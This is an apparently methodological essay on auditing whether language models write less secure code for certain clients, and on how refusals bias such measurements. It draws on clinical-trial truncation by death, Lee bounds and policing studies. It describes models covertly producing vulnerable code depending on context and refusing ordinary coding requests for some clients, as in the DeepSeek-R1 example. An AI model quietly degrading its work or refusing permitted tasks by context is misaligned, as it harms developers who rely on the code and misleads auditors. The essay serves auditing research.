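Suppose the model now refuses 80% of the reluctant draws. Out of 1,000 requests, the 500 ordinary draws produce 100 vulnerable programs. Only 100 reluctant draws end in code, and 40 of those programs are vulnerable. The study therefore scores 600 programs, of which 140 (23.3%) are vulnerable. The measured effect is 3.3 points, a third of the real one, and would fall short of conventional statistical significance even with 1,000 requests per context. If the model refused every reluctant draw, the study would find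 no difference.

Sorting the draws by reluctance would not correct the bias, even if the model's reasoning showed when it was reluctant. The context made the model reluctant, and the reluctance made the code worse, so comparing only ordinary draws would give 20% in both contexts and hide the whole effect.

Retrying refused prompts, as Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran did, changes the measured vulnerability rate in the login example but not in the reluctant-draws example. If attempts are independent, one retry in the login example raises completion in the sensitive context from 55% to 67.5% and lowers the misleading vulnerability rate from 26.4% to 24.7%. With unlimited retries, the model would eventually answer every task and the rate would return to 20%. In the reluctant-draws example, one retry raises completion from 60% to 84%, but the vulnerability rate stays at 23.3% however many retries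 follow, because each new attempt passes through the same filter. A high completion rate is therefore less reassuring if a study reached it by retrying.

### When the comparison is fair

The comparison is fair if the context doesn't affect which requests end in code. A model might refuse the riskier half of all login tasks, for example. If it would refuse the same tasks for any client, the completed programs on both sides answer the same requests, and the result holds for those requests only.

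The comparison can still be fair when the context changes how often the model refuses, as long as refusals within each task are unrelated to whether the code would have been vulnerable. The finished programs for each task are then a fair sample of what the model would have written. The researcher can compare the contexts task by task and combine the results, giving each task the same weight in both contexts.

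Unless all tasks are equally risky, the simple rate across them is safe only if the sensitive context also reduces completion by the same proportion for every task. For example, if it cut completion from 90% to 45% for login pages and from 60% to 30% for utilities, the finished programs would contain the same mix of tasks as before.

The comparison can be biased even when refusal rates are equal. Suppose the model refuses 80% of login tasks and 10% of utility tasks in the neutral context, and the reverse in the sensitive context. It completes 55% of requests in each context and writes equally secure code in both, yet the study finds vulnerability rates of 13.6% and 26.4%. Equal refusal rates can also mislead within a single task. If the neutral context in the reluctant-draws example also lost 40% of its answers, but at random, the model would complete 60% of requests in both contexts. The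 study would still report a gap of 3.3 points instead of ten.

A statistical test that finds no significant difference in refusals is even weaker evidence. With 100 requests per context, even refusal rates of 5% and 10% would not differ significantly by the usual tests. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against relying on either equal rates or a nonsignificant difference in experiments on people. They quote an early version of *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019), which concerns participants who fail a question about what they have just read. Different people may fail under different treatments, even if the same proportion fails each time.

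### Experiments that drop participants after treatment

Social scientists have often made this mistake. A post-treatment variable is anything the treatment could have affected, such as a participant's mood after reading a text. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them (47%), the researchers controlled for a post-treatment variable, dropped cases because of one, or both.

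To show the damage, they ran an experiment of their own with 1,234 people recruited online. All participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a state supreme court judge. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants were Democrats, and reading this lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

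After the biography, Montgomery and colleagues had asked participants how close they felt to Eid's politics. They then split the participants by their answers. Among those who felt close to her, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. Among the rest, it appeared to lower support by 0.46 points. Both results were highly significant, but neither is a valid estimate of the endorsement's effect.

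The endorsement had made Eid look more conservative, so it changed who felt close to her. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers mean more conservative, the people who felt close to her averaged 4.6 if they had read about the endorsement and 3.7 if they had not. The split therefore compared more conservative people who had seen the endorsement with more moderate people who had not, losing the balance that random assignment had created.

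Montgomery and colleagues advise researchers never to select on post-treatment variables. A study that measures the security of code cannot fully follow this advice, because a refused request produces no code to measure. Montgomery and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty when participants drop out, which can make selection nearly unavoidable.

Coppock describes a case that is even closer to matched prompts. In a 2015 experiment, White, Nathan and Faller emailed election officials to ask what they needed to do to vote, varying only the sender's name. Officials answered 70.5% of emails from non-Latino White names and 64.8% of emails from Latino names. This comparison is sound because a missing reply is a result, like a missing call-back in the résumé studies. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, which meant leaving out the officials who had not replied, since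 an email that was never sent can't be rated for friendliness. A program that was never written can't be rated for security for the same reason.

Coppock found the same error in 7 of 20 experiments on legislators and 9 of 29 on employers. The gap in replies to the voting emails was under six percentage points. A code study in which a model completes 95% of requests in one context and 55% in the other has a gap of 40 points, which leaves much more room for bias.

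### Police records of stops and force

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines how researchers measure racial bias in the use of force. Police records include the people officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass. If race influences whom officers stop, then comparing stopped people of different races means comparing groups that were selected differently.

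In their simplest illustration, officers stop white civilians only for serious crimes, such as assault, but stop minority civilians whatever they are doing. The white civilians in the records are therefore more dangerous on average, and officers use force against a larger share of them than of the minority civilians. A researcher who saw only the records would conclude that the police were biased against white people.

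In the analogy with police stops, a stop corresponds to scored code, and the use of force corresponds to a vulnerability. An officer's suspicion corresponds to the model's reluctance because it can lead to both a stop and force and is missing from the records. Adjusting for the time, place and circumstances of each stop does not remove the bias, much as breaking results down by task does not remove the effect of samples in which the model was reluctant.

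Knox and colleagues reanalysed roughly five million stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. The conventional method implied that police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race, while the corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction depends on an outside estimate that about a third of minority stops were discriminatory. In a *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026), they report that a coding error had set this share to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black civilians, and that fixing it slightly changes some estimates but none of the substantive conclusions.

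Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic about what such records can show. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* considers prosecutors who decide whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. The arrests may be discriminatory, but they happen before the prosecutor reads the file. Comparing arrested people with the same recorded facts can therefore reveal bias in charging, as long as no unrecorded factor both differs between the groups and affects the prosecutor's decision.

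This argument depends on timing, which is less favourable in a code study because the system prompt names the client before the model decides whether and how to write the program. A researcher could imitate the prosecutor's situation by naming the client only after the model had accepted the task. But the model could still refuse then, and the test would no longer resemble a product whose system prompt names the client from the start.

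### Where the police parallel breaks down

Code researchers know how many requests they sent, whereas police researchers rarely know how many people officers saw and let pass. In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) therefore multiply the ratio of force rates among stopped people by a factor that reflects how much more often officers stop minority civilians. They had to approximate this factor from population surveys, and their results suggest that ignoring it could understate the effect of race tenfold or more. To compare vulnerable code per request, code researchers can similarly multiply the ratio of vulnerability rates in completed code by the ratio of completion rates, which they can calculate directly from the study's own logs.

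The direction of the bias is harder to predict for code than for policing. Knox and colleagues assume that officers never stop white civilians in circumstances where they would let minority civilians pass. They also assume that force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make regardless of race as in discriminatory ones. Under these and other assumptions, the conventional method almost always understates discrimination. No similar assumption is obviously right for refusals, because a model might refuse either risky tasks or safe ones.

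The most important difference is that the missing police encounters have a known correct value, while refusals do not. An officer who lets someone pass uses no force, so the correct value for that encounter is zero. Knox and colleagues can therefore estimate the total effect of race on force once they know how many people of each group officers encountered, if their other assumptions hold. Entering zero for a refusal only gives the rate of vulnerable code per request.

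## Which question each vulnerability rate answers

A vulnerability rate that counts each refusal as zero measures how often a request leaves the client with vulnerable code. An auditor may instead want to know whether the model writes worse code for one client than for another. These are different estimands, which is what statisticians call the exact quantities that studies set out to estimate.

### Five estimands for one set of answers

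In the first invented example, the model received 1,000 requests in each context and returned 950 scored programs in the neutral context and 550 in the sensitive one. At least five estimands could describe the difference between the contexts.

| Estimand | Question it answers | Neutral | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability rate among scored code | How many of the returned programs are vulnerable? | 20.0% | 26.0% |
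| Vulnerable code per request | How often does a request yield vulnerable code? | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| Code not found vulnerable per request | How often does a request yield code in which the study found no flaw? | 76.0% | 40.7% |
| Effect among always-answered requests | Where the model would write code for either client, is the sensitive client's code worse? | Not determined | Not determined |
| Effect if the model had answered everything | Would the sensitive client's code be worse if no request had gone unanswered? | Not determined | Not determined |

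Both per-request rates measure a real effect of the context, because every request stays in the calculation and both contexts start with the same tasks. But this effect combines a change in the number of programs with a change in the share that are vulnerable. In the example, the rate falls from 19.0% to 14.3% because the number of programs drops sharply, even though the vulnerable share rises. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) makes the same point about trials in which some patients die. An outcome that combines death with health gives a well-defined effect, but it mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the survivors' health.

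The vulnerability rate among scored code measures that share on its own. However, the two rates being compared come from different sets of requests, so the six-point gap between them is not the effect of the context on any fixed set.

### What the counts leave open

Let S(0) and S(1) record whether a request would yield scored code in the neutral and the sensitive context, and let V(0) and V(1) record whether that code would be vulnerable. Always-answered requests have S(0) = S(1) = 1, and the effect among them is

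P(V(1) = 1 | S(0) = S(1) = 1) − P(V(0) = 1 | S(0) = S(1) = 1)

The researcher sends each request in only one context, and so never sees both S(0) and S(1) for it. Sending the same task again for the other client produces a new random draw, which might have differed from the first even with the same client.

If naming the sensitive client never makes the model answer a request it would otherwise have left unanswered, then all 550 requests with scored code in the sensitive context are always-answered, and 26% of them yield vulnerable code there. Trial statisticians call this kind of assumption monotonicity. Under this assumption, the neutral counts combine the programs for these 550 requests with 400 programs for requests the model would have left unanswered for the sensitive client. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* describes the same mixture among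 patients who survive on the more protective treatment.

The neutral context produced 190 vulnerable programs, but the counts do not show how many came from the always-answered requests. The rows below all fit the data equally well.

| Vulnerable neutral programs from the 550 always-answered requests | Neutral rate | Sensitive rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20% | 26% | 6 points worse |
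| 143 | 26% | 26% | None |
| 165 | 30% | 26% | 4 points better |

The effect if the model had answered everything depends on how many of the missing programs would have been vulnerable, which is unknown. Suppose that 20% of the 50 missing neutral programs would have been vulnerable, giving a neutral rate of 20.0%. The sensitive rate would be 18.8% if 10% of the 450 missing sensitive programs would have been vulnerable, and 32.3% if 40% would have been.

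This estimand is also incomplete until the researcher specifies what would lead the model to answer, because resending the prompt, adding an instruction never to refuse, and retraining an open model to refuse less could each produce different code.

### Outcomes that death leaves undefined

Medical statisticians call their version of this problem truncation by death. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes it from censoring, where an outcome exists but nobody recorded it. A patient who moves away before a quality-of-life interview still has a quality of life that researchers could have measured, but a patient who has died does not. Similarly, in a code study, a crash that deletes a finished program loses a real result, whereas a refusal produces no program to test.

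Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, says he encountered this problem in the early 1990s while advising the drug company Amgen on a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the motor neurons. The project had been trying to handle the dead patients' quality of life as missing data. Rubin argues that these values are undefined and illustrates the consequences with an invented trial in which higher scores mean better quality of life.

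| Patients who would | Share of patients | Score if treated | Score if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Live only if treated | 40% | 600 | Dead |
| Live only if untreated | 20% | Dead | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | Dead | Dead |

The drug keeps 60% of patients alive instead of 40%, and it raises the quality-of-life score by 200 points for patients who would survive with or without it, the only ones who have a score under both treatments. But comparing all treated survivors with all untreated survivors would make the drug appear to lower quality of life by 50 points. Treated survivors average 700, because one-third score 900 and two-thirds score 600. Untreated survivors average 750, because half score 700 and half score 800.

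Principal stratification sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed it as a general framework because the usual ways of adjusting for events after treatment do not estimate causal effects. Treatment affects whether a patient survives, but not whether that patient would survive under both treatments. Comparing treatments among patients who would survive under both, who form one principal stratum, therefore compares patients of the same type.

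Applied to code, the framework sorts requests into those the model would answer in both contexts, only in the neutral one, only in the sensitive one, or in neither. Only requests in the first group yield a program to judge in each context. Yang and Ding (2018), in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, call the effect in the corresponding group of patients the only well-defined effect on the outcome itself. They add that, without strong assumptions, researchers can only bound this effect.

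### The guideline for clinical trials

Drug regulators have a shared vocabulary for these choices. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the American edition of guideline E9(R1) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation across countries. It uses the term "intercurrent event" for anything that happens after treatment starts and affects either the meaning or the existence of a measurement. Refusals fit this definition. The guideline sets out five strategies, and three of them match estimands in the code example:

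- A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. Vulnerable code per request and code not found vulnerable per request are both composites. A refusal counts as a good result in one and a bad result in the other.
- A principal stratum strategy restricts the question to subjects who would, or would not, have the event under the treatments. The effect among always-answered requests belongs here.
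- A hypothetical strategy asks what would have happened without the event, as does the effect if the model had answered everything.

None of the strategies corresponds to comparing vulnerability rates among scored code. The FDA warns against grouping patients by the events they actually experienced, because patients who avoid an event on one treatment may differ from those who avoid it on the other. The agency also considers it inappropriate to summarise a life-saving treatment only by the average result among survivors.

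The two remaining strategies are treatment policy and while-on-treatment. The first ignores the event and uses whatever outcome follows, which is impossible when the event is death. The second uses measurements taken before the event. For code, this could mean judging a cut-off program by the part the model had written. FDA advises particular care with the while-on-treatment strategy when the event is more common under one treatment than the other.

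The guideline lets researchers choose a different strategy for each kind of event, which suits code studies well. If an answer hits the token limit, they can find out what the model would have written with more room by raising the limit. It is much harder to define what the model would have written if it had not refused. The FDA draws a similar distinction. It sees value in asking how patients would have fared without an additional medicine that the trial had to offer for ethical reasons. It is sceptical about asking how patients who stopped a drug because of side effects would have fared if they had continued.

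### Whether to ignore, credit or penalise a refusal

One argument for leaving refusals out is that attackers can exploit only code that exists, and a security measure should reflect what attackers can exploit, so researchers should score only delivered code. Both premises are reasonable if the measure is about exposure, meaning the danger from code that the client has received. A security team about to review finished programs for the sensitive client should expect flaws in 26% of them.

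The conclusion does not show that the model writes worse code for the sensitive client. That would follow only if the requests answered in each context were alike, and refusals can make them differ. Even to measure exposure, the team has to choose between the risk per program, which is higher for the sensitive client, and the total number of vulnerable programs, which is lower.

A refusal contains no flaws because it contains no code, but that does not make it secure. Security describes how a program behaves under attack, and a refusal provides no program to attack. People who argue that refusals should count as secure are confusing an answer with a program.

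If refusals counted as secure, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. In the invented example, crediting refusals would put "security" at 81.0% for the neutral client and 85.7% for the sensitive one. These figures are 100% minus the rate of vulnerable code per request. Although 85.7% of the sensitive client's requests did not yield vulnerable code, it would be wrong to call 85.7% of the answers secure, since more than half of those answers contain no code.

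The opposite view is that a refusal should count as a failure, like a vulnerable program, because neither gives the developer the secure program they asked for. Clinical trials sometimes do this, and the FDA gives the example of classing a patient who stops treatment because of toxicity as not successfully treated. In the invented example, counting refusals as failures would give a failure rate of 24.0% for the neutral client and 59.3% for the sensitive one.

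The argument is sound if the only question is whether a request produced usable, apparently secure code. But the 59.3% failure rate is a poor measure of danger because it combines the 45.0% of requests that produced no scored code with the 14.3% that produced vulnerable code. A model that never refused but wrote vulnerable code 59.3% of the time would have the same failure rate and be far more dangerous, because developers notice a refusal immediately but may deploy vulnerable code without noticing the flaw.

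CrowdStrike gives an example of a partly hidden failure. It asked DeepSeek-R1 for payment-processing code for a financial institution based in Tibet. The program contained hard-coded secrets and handled user data insecurely, although the accompanying text described it as following "PayPal's best practices". A developer who tried to run the program would have discovered that it was invalid PHP, but nothing would have drawn attention to the exposed secrets.

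Counting refusals as either good or bad requires a judgement about how much they matter. Rubin makes the same point about scoring death as zero when measuring quality of life. If the four groups in his invented trial were the same size, this score would make the drug's average effect exactly zero, even though the drug improves quality of life for every patient who would survive with or without it. He objects that such a score "conflates facts with value judgments". Patients disagree about whether death is better than a very poor quality of life, and developers will likewise disagree about whether a refusal is better than a flawed program, so any weight given to refusals should be explicit.

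### Buyers, developers and auditors

A buyer who can use several models will probably send a refused request to another one, so the relevant estimand is the vulnerability of the code that the client eventually receives. This resembles the treatment policy strategy, which cannot be used when the intervening event is death but can be used here because the client can still receive code after a refusal. Suppose that the second model always answers and that 20% of its programs are vulnerable, whatever the task or client. The sensitive client would receive 143 vulnerable programs from the first model and 90 from the second, or 23.3% of requests. The neutral client would receive 190 and 10, or 20.0%. These figures describe the combination of models and would change with a different second model.

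Some developers can use only one model, perhaps because their employer has approved no others. They should look first at code not found vulnerable per request, because they will have to write the missing programs themselves. Neither the vulnerability rate among scored code nor vulnerable code per request reflects that extra work.

To an auditor looking for hidden conditional behaviour, a refusal also counts as conditional behaviour, though it is overt. The auditor can report the 40-point drop in the completion rate without knowing anything about the missing programs.

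CrowdStrike's results show why refusals should be investigated separately. Because DeepSeek-R1 is an open model, the researchers could read its reasoning on the Falun Gong requests it refused. It often wrote a detailed plan, frequently with system requirements and code snippets, and then answered with a one-line apology. The researchers attribute the refusals to the model itself because they ran it without any external filter. A developer can see these refusals, even though their cause may be hidden in the model.

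The effect among always-answered requests measures the concealed part, whether the sensitive client gets worse code when the model would answer either client. It can differ greatly from the effect if the model answered every request, which was ten percentage points in the earlier example of reluctant draws. If the model refuses 80% of the reluctant draws, and reluctance is unrelated to how secure the neutral code would have been, the effect among always-answered requests is 3.3 points. If the model refuses all the reluctant draws, the effect is zero.

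A result of zero is right for an auditor who cares only about concealed flaws, because in this case the model visibly refuses whenever it is reluctant. It would give false reassurance to someone planning to retrain the model to stop refusing, because the retrained model might write the flawed code that the refusals had prevented.

### The objection to always-answered requests

Many statisticians distrust estimands for a group whose members nobody can identify. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, explain that researchers can observe only one of a patient's two possible survival outcomes, so identifying the patients who would survive under either treatment requires strong assumptions. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that this group may be small or even empty, and that the estimate relies on some assumptions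 that no real experiment could disprove.

The always-answered requests may also be unrepresentative. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026) note in *Causal Inference for All* that always-survivors are often healthier than other patients, and that advice based on them could expose everyone else to an ineffective or harmful treatment. Similarly, if a model declines to write login pages for a sensitive client but writes date converters for anyone, its always-answered requests will be mostly date converters. Finding no effect among them would be little evidence about the login page that a developer obtains by rewording the request.

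*University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Little, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Troxel, 2019) records a debate on whether such estimands belong in drug approval. One example was a vaccine's effect on the amount of HIV in the blood of people who would become infected whether or not they were vaccinated. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Daniel Scharfstein worried that the assumptions could reduce a randomized trial to the level of an observational study.

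Devan Mehrotra defended the estimand, which he had used for the main analysis of a vaccine trial. The vaccine was less likely to prevent infection than to keep the virus at a manageable level in people who caught it anyway, and he argued that only principal stratification could address that second effect. Tchetgen Tchetgen replied that he considered the estimand useful for explaining results and guiding further research, but not for setting policy.

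Auditing is closer to explanation than to drug approval, so Mehrotra's defence applies to it fairly well. The always-answered effect is a reasonable target for an investigation into concealed behaviour, but a poor basis for choosing a model. The FDA recommends reporting the size of the always-answered group alongside the effect. In the invented example, the group contains between 500 and 550 of the 1,000 requests, because sets of 950 and 550 answered requests must overlap by at least 500 and can't overlap by more than 550. An auditor should also report which tasks are likely to be in the group.

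Unlike trial statisticians, code researchers can send the same task in both contexts as often as they like. If the model completes a task every time in both contexts, nearly all requests for that task are probably always-answered. Tasks that it completes only sometimes are harder to interpret, because nothing links a particular random draw in one context to a draw in the other. Researchers could assume that the draws for a given task are independent across contexts. The always-answered effect then becomes a task-by-task comparison of scored code that gives more weight to tasks the model often completes in both contexts. Repeating the requests can't test that assumption, because no single draw happens in both contexts.

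Another approach, called separable effects, splits the treatment in two. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang describe a drug as having one component that affects survival and another that affects the outcome directly. Researchers might be able to separate the components literally in some coding services. If a separate filter decided which requests to block, and the model never refused, they could give the client's name to the filter, the model, both or neither. They could then compare code written with and without the name for the same requests that the filter had let through. This would not work for the refusals that CrowdStrike observed, because the same model both declined requests and wrote the code.

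## Estimating the effect on code that was never written

When the model that writes the code also declines some requests, nobody can inspect the programs it declined to write. The numbers of declined and completed requests still limit how much those programs could have changed the result. A researcher can calculate these limits without guessing how secure the missing programs would have been, then see how much each added assumption narrows them.

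### The best and worst cases

In the first invented example, the model left 50 of 1,000 neutral requests without scored code. The vulnerability rate over all 1,000 requests would be 19.0% (190 programs) if all 50 missing programs would have been secure, and 24.0% (240 programs) if all 50 would have been vulnerable. The range is much wider for the sensitive requests, where 450 programs are missing.

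| | Neutral context | Sensitive context |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs found | 190 | 143 |
| Missing programs | 50 | 450 |
| Lowest possible rate over 1,000 requests | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| Highest possible rate over 1,000 requests | 24.0% | 59.3% |

If the model had answered everything, the effect of the sensitive context would therefore lie between −9.7 percentage points (14.3 minus 24.0) and +40.3 points (59.3 minus 19.0). This range, like all the bounds below, does not account for sampling error.

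*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) credits the general framework for such worst-case bounds to the econometricians Horowitz and Manski. The framework suits yes-or-no outcomes, whose extremes are obvious. For wages, Lee had to choose the highest and lowest plausible values, and his interval for the effect of a training programme ran from −75% to +80%.

The interval for the code example is 50 points wide because 5% of the neutral programs and 45% of the sensitive ones are missing. Sending more requests would not narrow it unless the completion rates rose. Gaps of this size occur in real studies too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 models to judge texts under differently worded instructions. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of requests to pick the more relevant of two passages and gave unusable output for another 22.4%. A worst-case interval for any yes-or-no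 rate over those requests would be 47 points wide.

Some of the missing code may be recoverable. If 150 of the 450 sensitive answers had hit the token limit, and a higher limit turned them all into programs, the interval would shrink by 15 points without any assumption about refusals.

A common shortcut is to replace every missing result with one value. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, excludes refusals and then repeats the analysis with each one replaced by the most common answer to the same question. For most coding tasks the most common verdict is "secure", so this check would usually count refusals as secure programs. In the invented example it would give 19.0% and 14.3%, the two rates of vulnerable code per request. Many other pairs of rates are also consistent with the counts.

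### Trimming the neutral programs

An auditor looking for concealed flaws cares about the always-answered requests, which are those the model would answer in both the sensitive and the neutral context. Monotonicity is the assumption that the model would also answer in the neutral context any request it answers in the sensitive one. Under this assumption, all 550 requests that received code in the sensitive context are always-answered.

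Lee needed the same assumption to study Job Corps, an American programme that houses and trains disadvantaged young people. A randomized trial had found that the programme raised earnings, but it could have done so by raising wages or only by helping more people into work. Wages can be measured only for people with jobs. Lee assumed that the programme could move people into work or out of it, but not both. He then calculated what share of the workers in the group with higher employment accounted for the difference in employment. Trimming this share from the bottom of that group's wages gave one limit for the effect on wages, and trimming it from the top gave the other.

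In the code example, the neutral context has the extra programs. It yielded 950, of which 550 belong to always-answered requests and 400 (42.1%) do not. The researcher cannot tell which 400 to remove and so tries both extremes:

- If the 400 include all 190 vulnerable programs, none of the remaining 550 is vulnerable, and the neutral rate is 0%.
- If all 400 are secure, the remaining 550 include all 190 vulnerable programs, and the neutral rate is 34.5%.

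The sensitive rate for the same requests is 26.0%, so the effect lies between −8.5 and +26.0 points. Lee proves that bounds of this kind are sharp: no narrower interval is valid without further assumptions. This interval is narrower than the worst-case interval, but the two bound different estimands, so an auditor who wanted the effect on all requests could not use this one instead.

Some auditors may also be willing to assume which kinds of requests the model refuses. Imai (2008), in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*, shows how the bounds tighten if patients who would survive under both treatments are healthier than the rest. The equivalent assumption for code is that always-answered requests are safer than the rest, because the model mostly declines risky tasks. The neutral rate among them could then be no higher than the 20.0% for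 all neutral programs, and the effect would lie between +6.0 points, the observed gap, and +26.0 points. If the model instead mostly declined safe tasks, the effect would lie between −8.5 and +6.0 points.

Trimming does not correct for simplified code, because a request that produces a full application for one client and a reduced one for the other still counts as always-answered.

### When refusals can go either way

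Monotonicity fails if there is even one request that the model would answer for the sensitive client but not for the neutral one. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) lists this as an important limitation, because the condition has to hold for every person in a study, and develops bounds under a weaker, stochastic version. The strict version is especially doubtful for language models because their refusals are partly random. If every request had the same chance of refusal within each context, and refusals in the two contexts were independent, the model would answer about 27 of the 1,000 requests in the sensitive context but not in the neutral one.

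A context can also make a model more willing to do one task and less willing to do another. For example, a model may write a network scanner more readily for a government agency than for an unnamed client, but treat the agency's other requests with more suspicion. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) handles such cases by requiring monotonicity only among people with the same background characteristics. A code researcher could similarly require it only within each task and trim the results from whichever context completed that task more often.

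Bounds are possible even without monotonicity. Zhang and Rubin (2003) showed this in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification* for outcomes that are undefined because someone died or dropped out. In the code example, the always-answered group must still contain at least 500 requests. The bounds are widest if it contains exactly 500, and the researcher now has to trim both sides of the comparison.

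| Always-answered requests (500) | Programs before trimming | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context | 950 (190 vulnerable) | 0 of 500 = 0% | 190 of 500 = 38.0% |
| Sensitive context | 550 (143 vulnerable) | 93 of 500 = 18.6% | 143 of 500 = 28.6% |

The effect lies between −19.4 points (18.6 minus 38.0) and +28.6 points (28.6 minus 0). Dropping the monotonicity assumption lowers the lower bound by about 11 points and raises the upper bound by under three.

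Lee points out that this method is useful only if the two completion rates add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, the model might never answer the same request in both contexts. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, though it involves advice and opinions rather than code. They asked models about people with mental health conditions who were either American or North Korean. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 answered 40 of 60 about Americans and 17 of 60 about North Koreans. These completion rates add up to 95%, so without monotonicity the counts cannot establish that always-answered prompts exist.

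Kashif and colleagues' other set of prompts shows how much the bounds depend on counting refusals correctly. Llama 3.1 answered 27 of 60 prompts about Americans and only 2 of 60 about North Koreans. But an early version of the search for refusals only matched "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals that used a curly one, all of them to prompts about North Koreans. If they had not caught this, they would have counted 22 of those prompts as answered. A researcher applying Lee's method would then have trimmed 5 of the 27 answers about Americans instead of 25, and the bounds would have been far too narrow.

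### When differential refusal hardly matters

Suppose the sensitive context had yielded 930 scored programs, 242 of them vulnerable (26.0%), with the neutral figures unchanged. Under monotonicity, the researcher trims only 20 of the 950 neutral programs. The neutral rate among always-answered requests is then between 170 of 930 (18.3%) and 190 of 930 (20.4%), so the effect is between +5.6 and +7.7 points. With samples of this size, the observed gap has a margin of sampling error of nearly four points either way, so sampling error adds more uncertainty than the missing code does.

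The next table keeps the sensitive vulnerability rate among scored code at 26% and varies only how often the model completes sensitive requests.

| Completion rate in the sensitive context | Effect among always-answered requests, assuming monotonicity |
|---|---|
| 93% | +5.6 to +7.7 points |
| 90% | +4.9 to +10.4 points |
| 85% | +3.6 to +15.4 points |
| 75% | +0.7 to +26.0 points |
| 55% | −8.5 to +26.0 points |

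The lower limit reaches zero at a completion rate of about 73%. That is also where the sensitive context stops producing more vulnerable programs per request than the neutral one, and the match is no accident. With equal numbers of requests, the lower limit is

(vulnerable sensitive programs − vulnerable neutral programs) / scored sensitive programs

If monotonicity holds and sampling error is small, a context that yields fewer programs but a larger number of vulnerable programs must have worsened the code for some prompts that are answered in either context. An auditor can check this from four counts.

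Lee's results show that the width of the bounds depends much more on the difference in completion between groups than on the amount of missing data. Ninety weeks after the trial began, wages were missing for about 54% of participants, yet his bounds on the wage effect ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%, so the two groups must have had almost equal employment rates. After four years, when more of the Job Corps group than the control group had jobs, the data were compatible with effects from −3.7% to +11.2%, after allowing for sampling error.

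Similar completion rates are reassuring only if monotonicity holds. In the earlier login and utility example, the model could complete 55% of requests in both contexts while mostly refusing login pages in one and utilities in the other. Trimming would then remove nothing, and Lee's upper and lower bounds would both equal 12.7 points, a false effect. Without the monotonicity assumption, the bounds for the same counts run from −75 to +100 points.

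Lee describes a partial check of monotonicity for when completion rates are equal. If the assumption holds, the cases with an outcome should have the same background characteristics in both groups. For code, this means comparing the tasks behind the finished programs. The neutral context would have 100 login pages and 450 utilities, and the sensitive context would have 450 login pages and 100 utilities, so the assumption would clearly fail. The check cannot detect differences between draws of the same task.

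### Comparing the same tasks in both contexts

By sending the same task many times in both contexts, a code researcher can estimate how often the model completes it in each. For task t in context a, let

- c_a(t) be the completion rate of the task;
- v_a(t) be the vulnerability rate among its scored programs;
- w(t) be the weight of the task, chosen in advance and the same in both contexts, with all weights adding up to 1.

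The standardised vulnerability rate in context a is then

R_a = Σ w(t) × v_a(t)

and the standardised effect is R₁ − R₀. Completion rates do not enter the formula, so a task that the model often refuses counts as much as one it always answers.

In the login and utility example, 30% of login pages and 10% of utilities are vulnerable for either client. Weighting the two kinds of task equally gives a standardised rate of 20% for both clients, whichever tasks the model mostly refuses, and removes the false increase to 26.4%.

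The weights used to average effects across tasks have to match the question. Suppose that naming the client raises the vulnerability rate of login pages by 12 points and leaves utilities unchanged. The average effect is six points if the two tasks are weighted equally. Now suppose the model completes every request in the neutral context but only 20% of login pages and 90% of utilities in the sensitive one, with independent draws between contexts. The requests it would answer in both contexts are then mostly utilities, and weighting each task by its share of those requests gives an effect of only 2.2 points. Both figures are correct, but only the six-point figure applies to a client who needs as many login pages as utilities.

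Standardising does not correct the bias in the example of reluctant draws. That example has only one task, so there is nothing to reweight, and the sensitive rate stays at 23.3% and the measured effect at 3.3 points instead of ten. Standardising assumes that, within each task, the refused draws would have been as secure as the answered ones. Sending the task another thousand times would only estimate the 23.3% more precisely.

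Worst-case bounds remain valid in that example. The model wrote 600 programs for 1,000 sensitive requests, and 140 of them were vulnerable. The vulnerability rate over all sensitive requests is therefore between 14%, if none of the 400 unwritten programs would have been vulnerable, and 54%, if all of them would have been. The effect is between −6 and +34 points. This range includes the true value of +10, but the bounds don't show where in the range it lies.

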